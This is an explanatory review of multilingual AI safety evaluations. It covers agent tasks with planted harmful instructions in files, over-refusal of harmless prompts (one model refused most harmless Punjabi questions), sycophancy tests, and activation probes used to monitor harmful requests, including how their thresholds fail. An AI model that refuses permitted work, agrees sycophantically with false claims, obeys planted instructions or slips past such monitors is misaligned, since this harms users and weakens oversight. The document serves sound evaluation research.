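The institutes later tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The participants translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools into eight languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Human annotators assessed everything the agent did, including its reasoning and tool use.

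The conditions for passing depended on the type of task:

- If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse outright.
- If the task was harmless but a file or web page contained a harmful instruction, the agent had to avoid following it. Refusing the whole task was a failure.
- If a harmless task was vague or carried a hidden risk, such as a password in text for publication, the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification. Failing to operate the tools was also a failure.

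Pass rates were low for both models, which are not the ones from the earlier exercise:

| Model | Lowest language | Average | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, weights not public) | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| B (smaller, weights public) | 14% | 23% | 35% |

English had a slight overall lead, with about 40% for the two models together, but this came from Model A. Model B did no better in English than in other languages. No language was consistently safer or less safe across task types. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

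Incompetence makes a model look less safe in this test, whereas it makes a model look safer when a test measures a harm rate. Suppose an agent protects sensitive information in 80% of the harmless tasks it can carry out, in both English and Telugu. If it can carry out 90% of the tasks in English and 60% in Telugu, its pass rates are 72% and 48%. It seems much less safe in Telugu, even though it is equally cautious in both languages. In the actual test, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks even in English, with similar results in Hindi and some other languages.

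Translation directly caused some failures. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could search correctly and find nothing. One model nearly always answered in the language of the task, but the other did so in only about 50% of tasks in Telugu and at most 98% in any language.

Automated graders disagreed with people more often when judging agents than when judging ordinary answers. One of the two graders disagreed on 15% to 36% of agent tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

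Seah and colleagues note that even the language with the highest pass rate scored lower than the weakest category in the earlier exercise. They suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. But the exercises used different models, tasks and rules for passing, so the size of the drop is not informative.

### What 12.8% agreement means

Both exercises compared average rates, which can be equal in two languages even if a model fails on different prompts in each. *IndicSafe* compares results prompt by prompt. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered every translation. GPT-4o labelled each answer "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" or "ambiguous".

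The paper's main result is a cross-language agreement rate of 12.8%. A prompt counts as an agreement for a model only if the model's answers in all 12 languages get the same label.

The paper gives no figure for chance agreement, but the label shares provide an estimate. If a model's labels were independent across languages, the probability of 12 matching labels would be:

chance agreement = *p*₁¹² + *p*₂¹² + *p*₃¹² + *p*₄¹²

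Each *p* is the share of the model's answers that received a particular one of the four labels. Grok-3's answers were labeled "safe" 83.7% of the time, so its chance agreement is about 0.837¹², or 12%. For LLaMA 4 it is about 6%, and for each of the other eight models it is below 0.3%. The average across the ten models is 1.8%, so the observed agreement is about seven times the agreement expected by chance.

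Even so, the 12.8% figure understates the models' consistency. Suppose every prompt has a usual label, and each translation independently gets that label 84.3% of the time. All 12 translations would match on 0.843¹², or 12.8%, of the prompts. With three languages, all three would match on about 60%. The paper's statement that judgments diverge about 90% of the time is true of whole sets of 12 answers, not of pairs of languages. Agreement rates from benchmarks with different numbers of languages are not comparable.

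Some disagreements may not involve safety. The grader's instructions count an appropriate refusal as "safe", but "refusal" is also a separate label, so a model could refuse the same request in Hindi and Odia and get a different label in each. The definition of "unsafe" includes factual errors, so a model that knows less in Odia can seem more dangerous there.

The 200-token limit on every answer is another possible cause, because 200 tokens hold less text in a language with high tokeniser fertility. One Kannada answer in the paper's examples was labelled "ambiguous" partly because it was incomplete. Ambiguous labels were especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, and truncated answers could explain some of them. The researchers checked that two multilingual tokenisers recognised all the characters in the prompts, but this doesn't show how much text each of the ten models could fit into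 200 tokens.

Grading errors also reduce the 12.8% figure. The grader's kappa of 0.64 with human annotators implies that it agreed with them on about 76% of answers, if both used each label equally often. If its errors were independent across languages, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 correct labels on only about 4% of prompts. The observed figure is higher, probably because errors cluster on borderline prompts. The researchers also didn't repeat prompts within a language to measure how often labels change by chance.

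The harmless prompts give clearer evidence of a difference between languages. Of the 500 prompts, 125 were simple, harmless questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. On a test with only harmful prompts, this tendency to refuse would count as safety.

### Scoring a choice between two replies

A test can avoid unusable answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten replies. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), Shah, Singh and colleagues used this method to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They wrote two replies to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if it gives the agreeing reply a higher average log-probability per token. One prompt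 claims that eating only meat is the best diet and asks the model to confirm that plants are mostly toxic.

The study covers six models, 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic. It puts 19 languages in a high-resource group and 14, including Hindi and Telugu, in a low-resource group. The other five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) form a "zero-shot" group, which is almost absent from the data usually used to train models to follow instructions.

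| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the higher rates as a collapse of safety training. But a model that chose at random would score 50%, and the zero-shot averages run from 35% to 57%, so some of the increase may come from models that can no longer tell the two replies apart. In a forced-choice test, a model doesn't have to write a competent answer, but it still has to understand the prompt and the replies.

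The results by topic fit both explanations. For Qwen, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 points on safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models give no extra protection on dangerous topics, but a general loss of comprehension would also produce similar gaps on both kinds of topic. It would not explain why several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time, well above chance, on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. They may have preferred it for its wording rather than its meaning. In the published English examples, every agreeing reply begins with "Yes".

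Averaging over tokens, which made preferences look weaker in Kumar's bias audit, can even reverse them here. In this invented example, the total log-probabilities are the same under both tokenisers:

| | Agreeing reply | Disagreeing reply | Preferred by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −30 | −42 | |
| Average with the first tokeniser | −1.50 (20 tokens) | −1.40 (30 tokens) | Disagreeing |
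| Average with the second tokeniser | −0.75 (40 tokens) | −0.93 (45 tokens) | Agreeing |

Evaluators could check for such effects by scoring the same replies without the prompt. If the agreeing reply still scores higher, the model's choice of it isn't good evidence of sycophancy.

Shah and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with tokeniser fertility (the average number of tokens per word) in general-purpose models, and argue that splitting words into more tokens causes the safety failure. Their evidence is a correlation, and languages with high fertility also tend to have less training text, which could explain it instead. They also define a word as text between spaces. Burmese, Khmer and Lao don't normally put spaces between words, so a "word" in these languages may be a whole phrase, which makes their fertility look higher than it is.

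Two fluent speakers of each language checked the translated prompts and replies. They gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many translations they approved.

### Translated and locally written prompts

A translated prompt also keeps the assumptions of the place where it was written. In the multilingual joint test, one copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer described a violation, and a model would have been wrong to refuse it.

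Translated test sets can also omit local dangers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English benchmarks do not adequately cover harms rooted in local culture. It cites work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse, who found that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, described toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa, a West African language. An English benchmark is unlikely to mention these products, so even a perfect translation would miss the problem.

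Several teams have therefore written prompts for particular regions. The benchmarks in the review include IndoSafety for Indonesia, Qorgau for Kazakh and Russian, and UbuntuGuard for African languages. LinguaSafe combines translated, adapted and locally written prompts in 12 languages. Kenya's participants in the joint test of agents wrote ten fraud tasks of their own.

Locally written prompts give better coverage but make comparisons between languages harder. If a model gives more harmful answers to prompts written in Hausa than to a different set written in English, the cause could be the language, the subjects or how obvious the harm is. The review doesn't include figures that separate these causes. Evaluators could do so by translating in both directions, as in this invented example of harm rates:

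| Prompts written in | Tested in English | Tested in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 12% |
| Hausa | 15% | 30% |

Each row compares the same content across languages, and each column compares different content in one language. A translated English benchmark would produce only the top row and put the Hausa harm rate at 12%, while prompts about local dangers would put it at 30%. Testing the Hausa prompts in English as well shows that the model handles their content worse than the benchmark's content in both languages. *IndicSafe* used South Asian subjects but wrote its prompts in English, so it can't show whether prompts first written in Hindi or Telugu would give different results.

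## Probes for harmful requests

When a model answers a dangerous request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers train probes on the model's activations as it processes the request, before it starts to answer. Developers can also use these probes to monitor for dangerous requests. In 2026, three studies tested such probes in low-resource languages and reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

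### How a difference-of-means probe works

The simplest version needs a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers run each prompt through the model and record the activation vector at one layer, usually for the last token. They then average the vectors of the harmful prompts and those of the harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction that points from harmless to harmful:

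v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here μ_H and μ_N are the harmful and harmless averages, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score s(x) of a new prompt measures how far its activation vector, h(x), lies along the direction v. The probe flags the prompt if the score is above a chosen threshold.

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.3. A new prompt with the activation (2, 2) scores 2.8, so the probe flags it.

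Some researchers instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The direction of these weights may differ from the direction between the two averages. Both methods give each prompt a single score, so researchers can evaluate them in the same way.

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 4, 5 and 9, and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 6. The harmful prompt has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. With a threshold of 3, the probe flags every harmful prompt and one harmless one. If every score were 10 points lower in another language, AUROC would still be 0.78, but the probe would flag nothing. A high AUROC in another language therefore shows that some threshold could work reasonably well there, but the one chosen in English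 may not.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

AUROC also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Many studies take harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The two collections differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Hard negatives are harmless examples written to look like harmful ones.

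*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an English test suite for finding models that refuse too much, is a common source of hard negatives. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. The safe prompt "kill a Python process", for example, has the counterpart "kill a person". Other safe prompts use figures of speech, ask about historical events or request the private details of fictional characters.

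Probes have trouble with such prompts even in English. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models, which have no chat training, and tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for a classifier that used only the text. Their AUROC changed by at most 0.011 when Tsatsos applied them to distilled successors, which developers had trained further on text written by a stronger model.

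The probes' performance fell more with new prompts than with new models. On OR-Bench, a different English collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, AUROC for the four base models fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. It was at least 0.944 when ordinary Alpaca instructions replaced the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

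Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested difference-of-means probes for five models on 70 pairs of English requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one is harmful. For example, one might ask for help adapting malware for unauthorised use, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad data but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. The thresholds chosen on the broad data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

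The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. These prompts are therefore hard negatives when the harmful examples are their own unsafe counterparts, but not when the harmful examples come from AdvBench. Given these English results, a low AUROC or a useless threshold in Telugu is not by itself evidence of a language problem. Researchers need to compare it with the English result on the same prompts.

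### The case for a badly placed threshold

In June 2026, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argued in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models often register harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. Six of these (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba) are low-resource, which they define as making up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten are high-resource, with more than 1% each.

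The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues tested whether recognition of harmful requests had also fallen. They computed one direction in each model's activations from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest. The contrast between refusal and recognition was clearest for Qwen in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, even though the two could be told apart from its activations.

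The main change was that harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, so thresholds from the high-resource languages often worked poorly, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold. Apart from the threshold, the directions learned from the high-resource languages also helped. With the same target-language examples, a classifier using ten of these directions did better than one using a random direction.

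These AUROC figures use the labels of the original datasets, so mistakes by the automated grader that counted refusals can't affect them. The method also worked on harmful prompts from other sources. For Gemma, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 93.3% on MultiJail, whose translations come from native speakers, and 90.2% on IndoSafety, which includes prompts written in Indonesia. The conclusion fits earlier work by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a direction linked to refusal carries over between languages in which a model has had safety training.

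The main weakness of these tests is that they all took their harmless prompts from Alpaca. In English, Schwarz separated AdvBench from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.976 using only word counts. A probe trained on other languages can't match individual words in Amharic, which has its own script, but it may be detecting differences in topic and sentence form, which remain after translation.

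### The case for a missing English signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and then rewrote them to suit local usage. The researchers measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language:

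retained component = 100% × (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN)

Here r_EN is the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and r_L is the same difference in the other language. The result is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% if they are at right angles. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones along the English direction. These are the results for the corrected translations at layer 16:

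| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. The locally adapted prompts gave similar results, and Swahili on Llama was again the only large value, at 27.7%. Probes trained on English separated harmful from harmless English prompts well in every model, so a failure to find the English direction does not explain the low values. The pattern holds across three model families, and native speakers checked every prompt.

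The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Dividing it by the published cosines shows that the differences in the four languages were between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones. Most of the loss therefore occurs because they differ from the English ones in direction, rather than because they are shorter. A probe trained on Twi might still find a direction that clearly separates harmful from harmless Twi prompts.

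The choice of harmless prompts is again a problem. Oppong and colleagues took the Twi prompts from a collection of sentences with English translations, and those for the other three languages from different versions of Aya, a collection of instructions. The difference r_L therefore includes any contrast in topic or style between those texts and the harmful questions. If harmful Twi questions score 4 along the English direction and the unrelated harmless sentences score 4.5, the retained component is negative. With harmless questions on similar topics, it might have been positive.

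The same problem affects another of their results. The differences for translated and locally adapted prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, which Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of prompt have closely related meanings. But both differences are calculated by subtracting the same harmless average. If that average is far from all the harmful prompts, the two differences will be similar even if the prompts are quite different.

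### Easy and hard negatives in nine languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether the result of Aziz and colleagues depends on easy negatives. They trained logistic regression probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, then applied them unchanged to nine other languages. One set of probes used AdvBench and Alpaca, and the other used the two halves of XSTest. The translation model NLLB produced all the translations. Telugu, Swahili and Amharic make up the low-resource group, which is based on how much data NLLB's developers had for each language.

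The table gives AUROC for each model. The chrF column shows translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, which Balani and Panda measured by translating the XSTest prompts back into English and comparing their letter sequences with those of the originals.

| Language | chrF | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
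| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
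| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Transfer looks nearly perfect on Qwen with easy negatives, but with hard negatives the three low-resource languages score far below the rest on both models. The Amharic score on Qwen is barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.496 to 0.601. Balani and Panda conclude that the models represent harm less well in these languages, and that a misplaced threshold is not the only problem.

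The paper calls XSTest's 200 contrast prompts "safe requests" but uses them as the harmful class. According to Röttger and colleagues, those 200 prompts are unsafe and the other 250 are safe. The numbers in each class match the original, so the mistake is probably only in the wording. An English AUROC of 0.997 would also be hard to explain if both classes were safe. The paper also states that, with easy negatives, AUROC stays above 0.98 in every language, but its tables show lower values for Amharic on Qwen and for Telugu and Amharic on Aya.

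The two conditions differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, with harmful prompts from AdvBench in one and XSTest in the other. Balani and Panda also chose the layer with the best English score separately for each condition, which gave layers 13 and 23 for Qwen and layers 3 and 20 for Aya. Activations in later layers may be less similar across languages, so part of the drop could come from the change of layer. Results for both sets of prompts at the same layer would show how much.

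A larger problem is that Balani and Panda trained the probes on all 450 English prompts and then tested them on translations of the same prompts. Each Qwen activation has 3,584 numbers, so a probe can easily fit 450 labels by learning features of particular prompts. If the French version of a prompt produces activations close to those of the English version, the probe can label it correctly without having learned what harmful prompts have in common. The activations for English and Amharic versions may be less alike, in which case this shortcut would fail.

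Tsatsos's English XSTest results suggest that the shortcut matters. When whole types of prompt were held out, AUROC never exceeded 0.958, even for probes trained and tested on the same chat or distilled model. Balani and Panda's 0.993 for French may therefore overestimate AUROC on new prompts. The true gap between French and Amharic could be smaller than the table suggests, though an Amharic score near chance would still be poor.

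### Could translation explain the drop?

Bad translations could make harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, however well the model understands the language. Balani and Panda's best evidence against this explanation is that the AUROC drops differed between languages with similar scores on chrF, a measure of translation quality. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but replacing easy negatives with hard ones lowered AUROC on Qwen by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across all nine languages, the correlation between chrF and the drop on Qwen was −0.75. Without Amharic, which had the lowest chrF, it was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

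But chrF can miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. One safe prompt asks how to make one's wife "explode with laughter". If NLLB translates the idiom word for word, the Telugu sentence may seem to describe an explosion. Translating that sentence word for word back into English would restore the idiom and give a high chrF score. Other prompts depend on English words with two meanings, such as "coke", which can mean a soft drink or cocaine.

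Homonyms and figures of speech account for 50 of the 250 safe prompts, which limits how much such errors could lower AUROC. If the probe could not separate those 50 from unsafe prompts but handled the other 200 as well as in English, AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.90. If all 50 scored above every unsafe prompt, it would be about 0.80. These errors could therefore explain a substantial part of the drop in Telugu and Swahili, but not the Amharic score of 0.561. However, Amharic also had the worst translations overall, and no other language in the study has a similar chrF to compare it with.

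### Could tokenisation explain the drop?

A tokeniser that splits words into many tokens could also weaken a probe, because the model has to combine more tokens before it can represent the meaning. Balani and Panda define fertility as the number of tokens in the translation per word of the English original. On Qwen, it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. These figures are not comparable with counts of tokens per word in the target language.

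Fertility correlated with the drop in AUROC at 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, but only the Aya correlation was statistically significant. Fertility is also confounded with the amount of training text. After Balani and Panda adjusted for chrF, a language's resource level still correlated with the drop at about 0.70 on both models. When they also adjusted for fertility, the correlation fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither resource level nor fertility had a significant independent effect. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resource level and fertility.

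Comparisons of individual languages are also inconclusive about whether fertility explains the drops in AUROC. On Qwen, Hindi and Amharic have almost the same fertility (5.34 and 5.16), but AUROC falls by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception on both models, but on Aya its fertility is only 3.93, less than half of Amharic's 8.06, so its small drop there fits the fertility explanation.

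Comparing the same language on both models gives some evidence against fertility as the main cause. Aya's tokeniser cuts Amharic into over 50% more pieces than Qwen's, but the scores with hard negatives are almost equal, at 0.547 and 0.561. The two models differ in many other ways, including their training text, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to give one model a tokeniser with more Amharic words, continue its training, and measure the probe again.

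### How the three findings can coexist

The three studies measure different things, so most of their results are compatible. In an invented example, harmless English prompts score 0 on average, harmful ones score 10, and the threshold is 5. In another language, harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. The retained component is 8%, because the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is 0.8, compared with 10 in English.

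If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, AUROC depends only on the gap measured in standard deviations. Tsatsos gives the formula:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the example, d is 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.67, and AUROC is Φ(1.89), or about 0.97. The ranking is excellent even though only 8% of the English gap remains. But with a threshold of 5, the probe flags nothing, because even the harmful prompts score far below that threshold.

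If hard negatives (harmless prompts that sound harmful) average 0.6 instead of 0, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and AUROC falls to about 0.68. The table also shows what happens if a developer uses easy negatives to set a new threshold of 0.4.

| Harmless prompts | Average score | AUROC | Harmful flagged at 5 | Harmful flagged at 0.4 | Harmless flagged at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0.97 | 0% | 91% | 9% |
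| Hard | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0% | 91% | 75% |

The new threshold works well on easy negatives, as Aziz and colleagues found, but it would block three quarters of the harmless requests that sound harmful. A threshold of 0.7, halfway between the two averages, would still miss 37% of harmful prompts and block 37% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold can correct for a shift in the scores, but not for this much overlap between the two groups.

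The example does not explain the six negative values that Oppong and colleagues report. Under the same assumptions, a negative gap would put AUROC below 0.5. Some of these values come from models and languages that the other studies also tested, including Qwen in Amharic and Swahili:

| Study | Harmless prompts | Qwen, Amharic | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Translated Alpaca | AUROC far above chance | AUROC far above chance |
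| Balani and Panda, easy negatives | Translated Alpaca | AUROC 0.977 | AUROC 0.991 |
| Balani and Panda, hard negatives | Translated XSTest | AUROC 0.561 | AUROC 0.786 |
| Oppong and colleagues | Separate collections for each language | −1.2% retained | −1.1% retained |

The choice of layer is unlikely to be the main reason for this conflict, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 for Qwen and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. Aziz and colleagues also combined ten languages, but this doesn't seem to matter much, because Balani and Panda trained on English alone and also got high scores with easy negatives. The harmful prompts differ too, but the mismatched harmless prompts are the most likely cause of the negative values. The low retained components are therefore weaker evidence of missing representations than they first appear. Repeating the measurement with translations of one set of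 harmless prompts would show how much of the loss is real.

### What a target-language probe would add

None of the three studies shows whether a model's activations in low-resource languages contain enough information to separate harmful requests from hard negatives. Balani and Panda's probes learned only from English, so the Amharic result shows that a boundary learned from English fails in Amharic. The model may still distinguish harmful from harmless Amharic prompts along another direction. Aziz and colleagues used target-language examples, but their negatives were easy.

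Researchers could test this by training a probe on hard negatives in Amharic and evaluating it on types of prompt it had not seen. In English, when Schwarz trained new classifiers on the closely matched pairs, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. A high score would not prove that a model represents harm, because a classifier given only the words of the same pairs reached 0.955. An Amharic experiment would need a similar text-only comparison, and prompts written by Amharic speakers so that the result doesn't depend on English wordplay.

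A high score in such a test would suggest that the information is present but the English probe misses it. A low score would support Balani and Panda's view, though a linear probe at one layer can still miss information stored elsewhere. All three studies used activations from the last token of the prompt, and Balani and Panda cite evidence from Shravan Doda that such probes miss signs of danger at earlier positions. They also cite work in which detectors of hallucinated answers lose much less accuracy in low-resource languages, so not every kind of probe declines steeply.

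The models in all three studies have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Balani and Panda ran theirs in a compressed 4-bit form. Larger models may represent Amharic much better. Amharic and Swahili are the only low-resource languages that all three studies cover, so the studies' disagreement is weak evidence about low-resource languages in general.

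## Probes for truth, deception and hallucination

Researchers also train probes to detect falsehood. A truth probe predicts whether a statement the model reads is true. A hallucination detector predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong. Such errors usually happen because the model doesn't know the right answer. A deception probe looks for signs that a model is giving a false answer although it knows the true one.

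For any of these, "the probe works in Hindi" can describe three arrangements:

- A same-language probe learns from Hindi examples, and researchers test it on other Hindi examples.
- An English-trained probe learns only from English, and researchers apply it to Hindi unchanged.
- A multilingual probe learns from several languages, usually including Hindi.

### A truth direction that extends to German

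Early truth probes failed even within English. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" often broke down when a statement contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions in a model's activations:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P does so only for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones.

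A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ along that direction in proportion to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the difference is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements isolates t_G, which separated true from false English statements in Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.98.

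Bürger and colleagues also translated 600 statements into German and had a native speaker check them. The researchers report that t_G generalized to the German statements even though they found it using only English ones. This is encouraging, but German is closely related to English and has plenty of training text. A probe trained only on English could also learn a mixture of a general direction and one specific to English, just as the earlier probes learned a mixture when trained only on affirmative statements.

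### Wrong answers in five languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It classes Bengali and Urdu as resource-poor, following a 2022 survey of machine translation. Two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered questions in five tasks. Three tasks covered facts about places: their capitals, the countries they are in, and their official languages. The other two used science and humanities questions from Global MMLU, which the team did not test in Urdu.

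The team counted every wrong answer as a hallucination and tested three detection methods. One trains a small neural network on either the model's activations or the output of its attention mechanism, taken at the last layer and the first token of the answer. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, need no training. Both collect 20 answers to the same question from the model, on the assumption that the answers vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the answers, and semantic entropy compares their meaning.

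The table gives averages over the four models for the detector that uses activations.

| Task | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals | AUROC, same-language | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Capitals | AUROC, English-trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Capitals | AUROC, multilingual | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
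| Humanities | Correct answers | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | – |
| Humanities | AUROC, same-language | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |
| Humanities | AUROC, English-trained | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | – |
| Humanities | AUROC, multilingual | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |

On the factual tasks, accuracy fell by roughly half or more in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but same-language detectors lost far less. On the official-languages task, their average AUROC was higher in Urdu (0.86) than in English (0.83).

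Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the scoring rule, which accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer letter for letter. The team checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers on capitals in each language and found that the rule misjudged 10% in English and 20% in Hindi. In English, it typically accepted wrong answers. In other languages, it mostly rejected right answers that were spelled differently. If every mistake followed this pattern, the model's true accuracy would be about 76% in English and 64% in Hindi, instead of 86% and 44%, and the gap would shrink from 42 points to 12. Fifty answers are too few for a precise correction, but a detector trained on such labels partly learns to predict whether an answer's spelling matches the reference, rather than whether the answer is right.

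### What the loss ratio measures

To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues divide one by the other, with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100:

ratio = |accuracy in English − accuracy in the other language| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in the other language|

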